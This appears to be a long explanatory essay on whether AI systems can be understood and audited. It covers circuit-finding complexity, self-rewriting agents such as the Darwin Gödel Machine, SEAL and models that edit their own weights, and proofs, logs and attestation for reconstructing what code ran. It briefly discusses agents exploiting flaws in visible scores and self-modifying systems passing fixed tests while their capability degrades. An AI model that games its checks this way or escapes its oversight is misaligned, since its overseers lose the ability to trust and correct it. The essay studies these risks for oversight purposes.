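Many versions of the problem of finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output probably can't be solved quickly in every case. The version for a single input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. Finding the smallest circuit that works on all inputs is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may require considering every input. Some versions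 remain hard even if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

These barriers are provable, assuming the standard beliefs about such problems are right. But they apply to methods that must succeed on every possible network, including ones designed to be difficult. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks may be easier. Programs that plan deliveries or check computer chips routinely solve large examples of NP-complete problems, because real examples often have structure the worst cases lack.

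People also don't need the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues show that a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and has at least one part it can't do without, can be found quickly. Suppose a researcher removes the 512 units in a fixed order. The full layer works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more unit must break it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in nine tests. The circuit just before that point is quasi-minimal because it works but fails without the next unit, though it may be much larger than necessary.

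Researchers studying language models use other shortcuts. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs roughly four times as much computation when the number of places it examines in the model doubles. By comparison, doubling the number of units squares the number of possible subsets. The method does not solve the hard problem of finding the smallest circuit, because it does not guarantee that the circuit it finds is the smallest.

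### Do rules miss everything valuable?

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (March 2026), Quan Cheng argues that a language model can't be fully explained. On Cheng's account, a full explanation would provide a set of human-readable rules that described the model's behaviour on every input. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist and that a model's valuable abilities are exactly those that rules can't capture.

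The weak point is the comparison with expert systems. Those built in the 1980s were certainly weaker, but the argument holds only if every possible set of readable rules is weaker. If length doesn't matter, the digit classifier from the first section is a counterexample. One could write out its calculation as several hundred thousand simple instructions to multiply and add, and this list would recognise digits exactly as well as the network.

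Cheng could reply that nobody can read such a long list as a whole, but would then have to show that no shorter list would work. The history of expert systems doesn't establish this, because their builders could only use knowledge that specialists could put into words, whereas researchers can measure every number in a trained network and experiment on it.

Even if rules can't capture everything a model does, they can capture some valuable abilities completely, such as adding two-digit numbers. If Cheng excludes such abilities because older programs already had them, the conclusion becomes true by definition.

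Cheng also argues that AI can't provide the missing explanation, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from explaining itself, and a larger model that explained it would need explaining too. But Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, not whether a system can describe itself, and programmers have written many programs that print their own source code. People also don't need to understand whoever produced an explanation if they can check the explanation itself, as mathematicians did when they used Lean to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026.

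Cheng's deeper reason is that language and logic are discrete, while a model's numbers vary continuously. But computers store weights with a limited number of digits, and mathematics can describe continuous things exactly, as x² + y² = 1 does for a circle.

Cheng cites a theorem that is a more careful version of the idea. It states that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. This limits how short a complete explanation can be. But a model with many weights isn't necessarily complex in the relevant sense, as with the earlier example of a billion weights that all equal 1. An explanation may also be good enough if its errors are rare and harmless. Cheng accepts that partial explanations have scientific and safety value.

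### When several accounts are correct

Two correct accounts of a network can differ because they leave out different details. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. It checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those two results are the same. Describing it this way takes seven variables instead of the network's thirteen and leaves out the second hidden layer, but this description and the full list of weights are both correct.

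Simplicity can rule out some of the remaining accounts. A map that has memorised every name is a poor explanation because it is as complicated as the behaviour it should explain. But how simple an account is depends partly on the language it is stated in, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out about generalization. Simplicity doesn't clearly favour either counting or OR in the two-input network, and nothing important depends on the choice.

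The choice between accounts matters when they make different predictions. Suppose one account of a model is that it refuses harmful requests, and another is that it refuses requests containing certain words. Both may fit every request that researchers have tried. Researchers could distinguish them with a harmful request that lacks those words, if they think of that test. More generally, if two accounts' predictions differ for any input or any change to the network's numbers, someone with access to the network can check which is right. Accounts whose predictions never differ are different descriptions of the same mechanism. In practice, there are far too many possible tests to run them all.

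"Function" can also mean the reason training produced a unit. This reason, like the order of the training examples, may not be recoverable from the final weights. If so, the barrier is missing records.

Wood and Rebera's second reason is that humans cannot fully identify what a network's layers mean. They are right if "identify" means finding the only correct description, but humans can't do that for the two-input network either, and it is easy to understand. Méloux and colleagues' result and the mapping theorem show that certain tests cannot single out one account, but not that people can't understand a layer. Every accurate account of a large model may be too long for a human mind, but none of these arguments establishes that.

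## Kinds of self-rewriting software

The networks discussed so far stay the same while researchers study them. Wood and Rebera's remaining reason for opacity in principle is that some systems are allowed to rewrite their own programs while running. Many kinds of software fit this description to some degree, but they differ in what can change and in who or what approves the changes.

### A definition and a toy program

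Self-rewriting software follows the formula

P(t+1) = R(P(t), x(t))

Here P(t) is the program at step t and x(t) is its input. The rewriting rule R produces the next version of the program from the current version and the input. In a frozen system, R always returns the program unchanged.

As an example, this program keeps a running total that starts at 0:

1. Read the next number, x.
2. If x is greater than 10, replace line 3 with "Subtract x from the total".
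3. Add x to the total.
4. Print the total.
5. Go back to line 1.

Suppose the inputs are 4, 7, 12 and 5.

| Input | Line 3 in memory when it runs | Total printed | Total if line 3 had never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Add x to the total | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | Add x to the total | 11 | 11 |
| 12 | Subtract x from the total | −1 | 23 |
| 5 | Subtract x from the total | −6 | 28 |

A listing printed before the run still has "Add x to the total" on line 3, so from the third input onwards it doesn't match what is in memory. But the listing also includes the rewriting rule on line 2, so a reader can work out what will happen. The rule can produce only two programs, and a person can understand both in advance. Self-rewriting makes a program hard to understand only if the possible versions are too many or too varied to study beforehand.

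### Program or data?

A programmer could get the same totals for every possible list of inputs from a program that changes only its data, not its instructions. In this version, a variable s starts at 1, line 2 sets s to −1 when x is greater than 10, and line 3 adds s times x.

The same trick works for any self-rewriting program. An interpreter is a program that reads another program's instructions from memory and carries them out. If an interpreter runs the five-line program, the interpreter's own code never changes, and line 3 is just text that it edits. A processor is also a fixed interpreter, built in hardware. Even if line 2 overwrote itself and so changed the program's rewriting rule, the processor would carry out the new instructions the same way as the old ones.

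The line between program and data is therefore partly conventional, and a company can't make a system clearer by calling its changing parts "data". Its clarity depends more on how much of its behaviour those parts determine. The variable s has only two values, so someone who knows the fixed instructions can predict nearly everything the program does. An interpreter's memory can hold any program, so someone who knows only the interpreter can predict almost nothing. Neural networks are closer to the interpreter, because one can learn very little from the fixed code that multiplies and adds without also knowing the weights.

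### Four kinds of change

| Kind | What changes | What usually stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine code altered in memory | Individual instructions | The processor |
| Code compiled while running | The machine code | The source code |
| Weights updated in use | The network's weights | Its layout and the update rule |
| AI agents that edit themselves | Tools, written instructions or source code | The language model inside the agent, and the tests for new versions |

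Some early computers that kept programs and data in the same memory relied on programs altering their own machine code. EDSAC, which began running in Cambridge in 1949, originally had no other convenient way to go through a list of numbers. A program carried out an instruction such as "add the number in cell 100" and then added 1 to the instruction itself, so that next time it referred to cell 101. Later machines kept the cell number in a separate register, so programs could change that number instead of their own instructions. Alan Turing suggested a more ambitious use in 1947, when he remarked that letting a machine alter its own instructions would provide a mechanism for learning from experience (quoted in Fan, He and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*).

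Web browsers compile a page's code while it runs to make the page faster. If a function has only ever added whole numbers, the browser can produce a fast version that first checks that its inputs are whole numbers. When the function receives text instead, the check fails and the browser goes back to a slower, general version. The machine code may differ between two visits to the same page, but unless the compiler has a bug, every version does what the source code specifies. The software is literally rewriting itself, but this adds hardly any opacity because engineers can read the source code.

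When weights change in use, the new version usually has no such specification to match. A spam filter might take a step of gradient descent each time a user marks a message as junk. The gradient descent formula is the rewriting rule, the weights are P, and the marked message is x. The developers wrote the rule, but the weights a year later depend on which messages thousands of users marked as junk.

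### Does a frozen model that writes code count?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act in a loop, for example by running commands and reading the results. The model's weights are often frozen, but the model can write and run new code.

Suppose an agent writes a short script to average a thousand numbers, reports the answer and deletes the script. It will handle the next request with the same program as before, so by the formula it has not rewritten itself. If it instead saves the script as a tool and uses it in later tasks, the agent has changed, even though its model is the same. Wang (2026), in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, similarly points out that an agent can improve without a new model, for instance by learning to choose the right tool.

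This definition could seem too broad. A user who asks a chatbot to answer in French from now on also changes how it handles later inputs. Such cases arise because the line between program and data is blurred, so it is sensible to state which parts of a system are frozen instead of giving the whole system one label.

The deleted script also shows that Wood and Rebera's worry about not knowing which code was running applies to software that doesn't rewrite itself. The script rewrote nothing, but nobody reviewed it and it is now gone.

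Some agents change themselves while they work. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a programming agent called Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while solving a software problem. Gödel Agent uses "monkey patching", which replaces parts of a program in memory while it runs. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Gödel Agent's cycle, in which the agent reads its current code, measures its performance, patches the code and calls itself again. Monkey patching doesn't alter the files on disk, so they stop matching what is in memory, as the five-line listing did.

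### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known recent systems work more slowly and keep their old versions. They take their name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers such proofs impossible in practice and uses tests instead.

Their system starts with one simple programming agent, built around a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats a cycle:

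1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. High-scoring agents have a better chance, as do those with few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts another 50, and the strongest agents go on to more.
4. If its code runs and it can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise, the system discards it.

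After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent scored higher, 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, so part of its gain on those tasks was probably luck or a better fit to them.

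The improvements were ordinary engineering. For example, agents could now view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The improvements also worked with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on which the original agent scored 19.0% and the improved one 59.5%.

No person approves each change. The tests determine which agents survive and how often they become parents, and the agents can't edit the code that manages the archive and selects parents. Zhang and colleagues also monitored the changes, ran everything in isolation, and did not use the resulting agents on real software. The system builds a new agent from each promising parent and keeps the parent's code unaltered in the archive, rather than rewriting an agent while it runs.

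### Successors in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure part of the code that agents can edit, so part of R in the formula can now change along with P.

The researchers tested the new system on tasks such as predicting whether a conference would accept a paper. On that task, the score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing system designed by people. Some of this gain was trivial, because the first agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. A transfer experiment gives good evidence that the system had become better at rewriting and not only at its tasks. After runs on paper review and robotics, the researchers took the evolved procedure for making changes, held it fixed, and applied it to agents that grade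 mathematics solutions. It started from the original grading agent and, within 50 attempts, produced one that scored 0.62. The original procedure produced no improvement in the median run.

The features it had added included a record of scores across versions and a memory of which ideas had worked. The tests stayed fixed, as did the method for selecting parents in the main experiments. The researchers published logs of every code change.

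Other successors vary how the system picks or judges agents. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes two. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses an agent to modify partly by how well its descendants have done. The Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer that gives early feedback and evolves together with the programming agent, so part of the judging changes too. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system of the same name, in which an agent can also learn from how an agent of a different lineage handled the same task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that this system scored 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. These scores are far above the 2025 results, but the agents use a newer language model, so the difference doesn't measure how much the method of rewriting has improved.

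AIDE², from the company Weco AI, rewrites an agent that does machine learning research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let it run for eight days. It proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A version that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The system kept a rewrite only if the new agent beat the best previous grade on data that the agent being rewritten never saw. This makes it harder for an agent to get accepted by exploiting flaws in the scores it can see.

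"Self-improvement" describes this run loosely, because the agent that wrote the changes was the engineers' version and used a stronger language model than the agent it was rewriting. When Srikanth and colleagues gave the job to one of the new agents, it also produced accepted improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it did the job better. Wen (2026) concludes in a survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that some systems have become better at producing updates in limited settings, but that nobody has yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

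### Models that change their own weights

All these agents leave the language model's weights alone. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that changes them. When the model receives a passage of text, it writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. A standard training procedure then updates the weights:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

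where θ is the old weights, SE the self-edit, and SFT supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the text in the self-edit. To teach the model to write useful self-edits, the researchers tried out many, tested each updated model, and trained the original to write more edits like the successful ones.

They then asked questions about passages that the model could no longer see:

| Method | Correct answers |
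|---|---|
| No update | 32.7% |
| Training on the passage alone | 33.5% |
| Adding self-edits, before the model learned to write better ones | 39.7% |
| Adding text written by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3% |
| SEAL | 47.0% |

In a test on visual puzzles, each self-edit chose training settings and ways to vary the examples. After the model learned to write better self-edits, 72.5% of them led to a correct answer, up from 20%. The test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew a good update could solve.

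*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, but that SEAL restricts it to training data and settings for a fixed update procedure. Even so, when the model edited itself for one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. A change can therefore damage unrelated abilities, so test results for one version may not hold for the next.

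In November 2026, Fan and colleagues reported that a language model with 27 billion weights had improved itself without any training procedure. The model received its own weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems, and a limited number of test runs. It wrote small programs that changed the weights directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, mainly because fewer answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them, including one with 9 billion weights whose accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0%.

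Before each edit took effect, the software running the experiment tested it once on problems the model could not access. The model then submitted or withdrew the edit. In eight sessions, it withdrew five edits and submitted three. Every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last, so each session was a separate attempt at a first rewrite.

The best edit simply added 0.5 to one type of setting, the time-step bias, in every layer of a certain kind. An ordinary training step may shift billions of weights by different amounts, which nobody could describe in a sentence. A system that rewrites itself can therefore leave a clearer record of what changed than ordinary training does, though why this setting affects how soon the model stops is a separate question.

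The model's own diagnosis was less reliable in another experiment. The researchers damaged one matrix, a table of weights, in a copy of the model, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5% to 0%. The model correctly identified the matrix and limited its extreme values, but it made similar changes to 19 others, and accuracy recovered to 33.0%. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy recovered to 55.0%, which showed that most of the model's changes were harmful or useless.

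*WeightRec* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to systems that recommend products or films, which have to keep up with changing tastes. A language model writes short programs that edit the recommender's weights, and the system tests each program on user behaviour more recent than the data used to write it. The system keeps the accepted programs in a chain that it can reapply as new data arrives. After three rounds of new data, the recommendations scored 25% higher on average than with ordinary continued training.

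### Who approves a change?

| System | What decides whether to keep a change | Old versions |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Fixed tests | An archive of every working agent |
| Hyperagents | Fixed tests | An archive, with published logs of code changes |
| AIDE² | A hidden grade | Earlier agents stay available to the agent that writes the next change |
| SEAL | Nothing, once the model has learned to write edits | No archive, though developers could save each update |
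| The 27-billion-weight model | One hidden test, then the model itself | The original weights |
| WeightRec | Performance on later data | A chain of accepted edits |

Most of these changes are kept if they score well on automatic tests, which people choose. A new version can pass without anyone understanding it. But all the systems except SEAL keep earlier versions or a record of edits by design, because they need something to compare, reuse or build on. Researchers can use the same files to examine a change afterwards, although gaps in the logs or stored copies limit what they can learn.

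### Is ordinary training self-rewriting?

Wood and Rebera suggest that even ordinary machine learning systems have "self-determined a portion of their programs". The gradient descent formula supports this in one sense, because it computes each new set of weights from the current one.

But it is misleading to call the network the author of its program on that basis, because people wrote R and usually chose the data. The earlier single-weight network, which moved from 0 towards 3, was no more self-determined than a thermostat. "Self-determined" is also an odd word for Wood and Rebera to use, since they hold that machines only execute processes and do not "decide" or "choose". The model's contribution varies a great deal between systems. In ordinary training it supplies only its current weights and outputs, in SEAL it also writes the training data, and in Fan and colleagues' experiment it wrote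 the changes to the weights.

For opacity, when a change happens matters more than who or what makes it. Once training ends, developers can save the weights and test the exact version they will release, even if software made unusually deep changes along the way. For example, doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an AI agent that alters a network's data, objective, update rule and architecture during training. If the developers then freeze the network, people know which program to study, however hard it is to understand.

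When software changes after release, the version in use may be one that nobody has tested. Wood and Rebera's third reason covers only changes of this kind, not training before release. Good examples are a spam filter that learns from its users and an agent that patches its own tools halfway through a job. The Darwin Gödel Machine is not a clear example, because its agents changed in a laboratory and each one kept the same code while it worked on a task.

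A system can also alternate between the two. A drone might rewrite its software at its base every night but fly each mission with a fixed program. Its crew could copy and test that program before take-off, even if no person had written any of it, but they could not do this with code that the drone wrote in flight.

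## Whether anyone can know what code was running

When a drone rewrites its software in flight, Wood and Rebera think that people cannot "see with certainty" afterwards which code was running. Their argument seems to be this:

1. The system may change its program while in use.
2. Nobody sees each change as it happens.
3. So nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running at a given moment.

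The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise. Nobody watches a bank's computers change a customer's balance overnight, but the bank can work out the balance at any past moment from the opening balance and the list of transactions. The missing premise is a reason why people can't work out a program's past code in the same way.

The argument has to show that people know less about what code a self-rewriting system ran than they would about a frozen one. "Certain" can't mean absolutely certain, because a stray particle can flip a bit in any computer's memory, so nobody has that certainty even about a frozen system.

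Predicting what a system will become differs from finding out what it was. Nobody can predict a spam filter's weights a year from now, but if the company keeps every message that users mark as junk, it can later work out what the weights were on any day. Wood and Rebera's sentence is about the past, though they also worry that opaque systems are unpredictable.

### Why no general method can predict every rewrite

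Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. It also applies to self-rewriting programs if we count the versions a program produces as part of its output.

No method can tell for every program whether it will ever replace its own line 3. For any program p, someone could write a second program that runs p on a scratch copy of the memory and replaces its own line 3 once p halts. Predicting the replacement would then mean solving the halting problem for p. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* uses the same construction to show that no program can recognise every computer virus, meaning every program that copies itself into others.

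If p is Antihydra, nobody knows whether the new program will ever rewrite itself. This kind of unpredictability is not special to self-rewriting software, since nobody knows whether a program that cannot rewrite itself, but runs Antihydra and then prints "hello", will ever print anything.

Engineers who have tested one version of a program would like to know whether the next version behaves the same way. The computer scientist Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no method can always tell. Suppose that D could decide whether any two programs behave alike. Cohen describes a program that turns at random into one of two versions:

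- P1 runs D on P1 and P2, and prints 1 if D's output is "same".
- P2 also runs D on P1 and P2, but prints 0 if D's output is "same".

D is wrong whichever answer it gives. If it outputs "same", the two versions print different numbers. If it outputs "different", neither version prints anything, so they behave alike.

Cohen adds that people can still detect any particular virus. If a virus always starts with the line 1234567, a computer can refuse to run programs that start with that line. The virus's author can then change the line, so a method that detects one version may fail on the next.

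### Tests that every version passes

Most systems in the previous section keep a change if it does well on automatic tests. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test that always gives a verdict can accept every improvement and nothing else. In the paper's simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the test on itself, then outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. So the test either accepts a program that is no better or rejects one that is better.

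A test that makes random choices has the same problem, even if it only has to be right two times out of three. Keeping the test's code secret makes the troublesome replacement harder to write, but the replacement still exists.

A test that runs a fixed number of candidates for at most T steps each can reliably find one that scores higher within that limit, if there is one. The troublesome replacement can no longer defeat the test, because it would have to run the whole test inside itself, which takes more than T steps.

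But such a test measures only what a program does within the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of versions in which each one solves more tasks quickly but fewer tasks overall. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved more slowly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| After one change | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| After two changes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
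| After three changes | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three changes pass the test, although the final program can solve only half as many tasks as the original. An occasional check with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Knowing that every version passed its test is therefore not enough to predict where a long series of rewrites will lead.

### Proving things about one program

People can still study one program at a time despite these theorems. In *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007), Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg developed a way to prove facts about programs that change their own instructions. Myreen explains in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* that their method allows several blocks of code to occupy the same place in memory at different times. The proof has to show that one of the permitted blocks is there whenever the processor reaches that place.

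The five-line program from the previous section is simple enough to show how such a proof works. It adds each input to a total until an input is greater than 10, at which point it changes line 3 from "Add" to "Subtract". The claim to prove is that the total always equals the sum of the inputs before the first one above 10, minus the sum of that input and all later ones.

Line 3 has two permitted forms. Each time the program returns to line 1, one of these descriptions should be true:

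- **Adding:** No input has been above 10, line 3 is "Add x to the total", and the total is the sum of the inputs.
- **Subtracting:** Some input has been above 10, line 3 is "Subtract x from the total", and the total is as claimed.

"Adding" is true at the start, when there are no inputs and the total is 0, and it stays true as long as every input is 10 or less. When a larger input arrives, line 2 changes line 3 before line 3 runs, so the program subtracts that input and "Subtracting" becomes true. Line 2 can then only replace line 3 with the same text, so the program subtracts every later input and "Subtracting" stays true. This argument covers every possible list of inputs, and nobody has to watch the program run.

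Cai and colleagues used a proof checker to verify many small programs, including some that generate new code as they run. Their proofs show that if a program finishes, its result is correct, but not that it will finish. The proofs also leave out the instruction cache, a small, fast memory where a processor keeps copies of instructions. If a program changes an instruction in main memory, the processor may still run the old copy from the cache. So even a perfect snapshot of main memory might not show which instructions were running.

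### A compiler that overwrites its own code

Myreen included the cache in a proof about a more useful kind of program, a just-in-time compiler. The compiler translates another program into machine code while that program is running, as a web browser does. The programs it translates can use only eight kinds of instruction, but these are enough to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

In one version of the compiler, every jump to another part of the program starts out as a call to the code generator. The first time the program takes a jump, the generator translates the instructions at the jump's destination, if it hasn't already, and overwrites the call with a direct jump. Jumps the program never takes remain calls. Two runs of the same program on different inputs can therefore leave different machine code in memory.

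The proof describes what every possible state has in common, without predicting which machine code will be there. In each state, the machine is holding the right numbers, it has reached the right point in the program, and every instruction translated so far is correct. A jump counts as correct whether it calls the generator or goes directly to the right place. Myreen shows that each instruction preserves these facts, so if the original program finishes, the machine code also finishes, with the same result.

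The project needed about 4,500 new lines of proof scripts and supporting code, in addition to about 8,200 existing lines. The first version of the compiler, which translates the whole program before running it, found the greatest common divisor of 2 and 200,000,000 in 0.13 seconds, about as fast as an ordinary compiled program. The proof relies on a model of the processor, much of which researchers had tested against real chips. But Intel's manual was ambiguous about what clears the cache, so Myreen assumed that only one type of jump does.

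This example suggests that people can sometimes know what a system did without knowing which code ran. Someone who has proved that every version gives the right result can rely on the result without knowing which version produced it.

Researchers are extending such proofs to more realistic software. Buzzetti's *Smocq* (June 2026) presents a tool for proofs about real machine code that alters its own instructions, or even parts of them. It works through a toy program in detail and sketches a proof for a hot patcher, which updates software without stopping it. But people wrote the rewriting rules in all these examples, and the rules are fairly simple. If a language model wrote the changes, a proof would have to cover anything the model might write, or the system would need a fixed check that blocks unsuitable changes.

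### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed the strictest check of this kind. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the designers' assumptions about the environment, and a utility function, which measures success. Utility might be the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

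The proof searcher looks for a piece of code that would rewrite the machine, together with a proof that

utility of running this code now > utility of carrying on unchanged

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the code, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. If the machine kept its current software, it might find a better rewrite later, so the proof also has to show that rewriting now is better than waiting.

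In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns a reward each time it presses a lever, but its initial program begins with a very long set-up phase. A short proof could show that the machine should skip the set-up and start pressing.

If the axioms are true, people can be sure that every rewrite improves the machine's expected utility, even if nobody has seen the new code. They may still not understand the code, much as mathematicians could be sure of the Riemann hypothesis before understanding its proof. They also have to trust the axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, and so are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

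The machine also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Suppose its current program runs Antihydra and outputs 1 if Antihydra halts, and the machine earns the same reward for outputting 1 however long it takes. A program that outputs 1 immediately would almost certainly be better, but to prove this, the machine would have to prove that Antihydra never halts. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version, which accepts any rewrite it can prove is no worse. That version could switch at once, because the new program is at least as good whether or not Antihydra halts.

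Moser and colleagues prove that any test that accepts only provable improvements must miss infinitely many real ones. A machine with limited time and memory will miss many more, because it can't find every proof.

### Proving a successor's reasoning sound

A machine that keeps rewriting itself must also account for the proofs its later versions will find. Suppose an agent, A, plans to hand over to a successor, B, that has the same axioms and acts only after proving an action safe. A's goal is to prove in advance that whatever B proves is true.

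Löb's theorem makes this very difficult. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem for any logical system at least as powerful as ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. So A can prove that B would be right about X only if A can already prove X itself. If A could prove this for every X, including "0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, and its axioms would be inconsistent.

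A could check each of B's proofs before B acts, but that would defeat the purpose of handing over. A could instead give B weaker axioms that A can prove sound, but the axioms might then get weaker with every generation. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this problem the Löbian obstacle. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a machine that rewrites itself can't affirm that its earlier reasoning was sound.

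Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. It also mentions endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the usual logical rules for knowledge and belief so that Löb's theorem no longer causes the problem. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility instead of requiring a proof. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents would keep their properties over time.

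Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about reasoning as strong as its own. People who study the system from outside can use stronger axioms, much as ZFC can prove that the 192-state machine searching for a contradiction in New Foundations never halts. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a self-rewriting system must be opaque to people.

### Recomputing past versions

Finding out what a program was in the past can be much easier than predicting what it will become. In the formula P(t+1) = R(P(t), x(t)), the rewriting rule R is deterministic if the same program P(t) and input x(t) always produce the same next version. If it is, someone who has R, the first program P(0) and all the inputs can compute P(1) from P(0) and x(0), and so on to any later version, without having seen any of the changes.

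The recorded inputs to the five-line program were 4, 7, 12 and 5. Anyone who runs the original listing on these inputs will find that line 3 added the first two and subtracted the last two.

Now suppose that only the final program and its total of −6 survive. The inputs could have been 4, 7, 12 and 5, or just 5 and 11. With 5 and 11, the program adds 5, changes line 3 when it receives 11, and then subtracts 11, which also gives −6. The change happened at the third input in the first history and at the second in the other. Because the records of the inputs are missing, the final state isn't enough to tell which history is right.

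An incomplete log is sometimes enough to work out what code was running. Suppose the log contains 4, 7, a gap for one missing input, and 5. The final program has "Subtract" on line 3, so some input was above 10, and only the missing one could have been. If it was x, then 4 + 7 − x − 5 = −6, so x was 12.

Random choices don't prevent this kind of reconstruction if the system records them, because each one can be treated as another input. Most software gets its random numbers from a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, so the system only needs to save the seed. If an AI agent relies on a language model, the log can include the model's outputs, so nobody has to run the model again. Systems that do several calculations at once may also need to log the order in which the calculations finish, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results.

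It is often simpler to save every version of the program. Then R doesn't have to be deterministic, and nobody needs the inputs to find out which code was running. An hour of uncompressed high-definition video from a drone's camera, at 30 frames a second, takes up about 670 gigabytes, while a thousand copies of a one-megabyte program take up one gigabyte. For large networks, saving only the changes can take less space. Each copy of the 27-billion-weight language model that edited itself takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but its best edit was a short instruction to add 0.5 to certain settings. Explaining why the program changed still requires the inputs.

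### Chained hashes, attestation and reproducible builds

A record is useful only if people have good reason to think it is complete and unaltered. Engineers have several tools for this, and each depends on trusting something.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. In a chain of hashes, each hash depends on the previous hash and the new entry in the log. A toy version starts from 0 and, for each entry, multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The entries 4, 7, 12 and 5 give the hashes 4, 47, 94 and 72. If a copy of the log has 9 in place of 12, the hashes are 4, 47, 91 and 42, and the last one doesn't match the original's.

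Two logs with the same hash are easy to find in this toy version, but nobody knows a practical way to find them for a real function such as SHA-256. If someone outside the system keeps the latest hash, they can later check the entire log against it. A match only shows that the log hasn't changed since the system wrote it. If the system recorded the wrong input or left one out, the hashes will still match.

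An attestation is a signed report from trusted hardware that identifies the code a machine has loaded. The hardware calculates a hash of the code and signs it with a secret key. Someone elsewhere can verify the signature using public information from the manufacturer, then compare the hash with that of the program they expected. They have to trust the manufacturer and the chip.

An attestation made when a program starts doesn't cover later changes. For the five-line program, the attestation would still match the original listing after line 3 had changed. One solution is to divide the system into a small fixed part and a part that can change. The fixed part calculates a hash of each new version, adds it to the chain, and only then lets the version run. An attestation can cover the fixed part and the chain can cover the rest. This works only if the changing part can't alter the fixed part or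 run code without going through it. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a similar division, since its agents couldn't edit the code that managed the archive.

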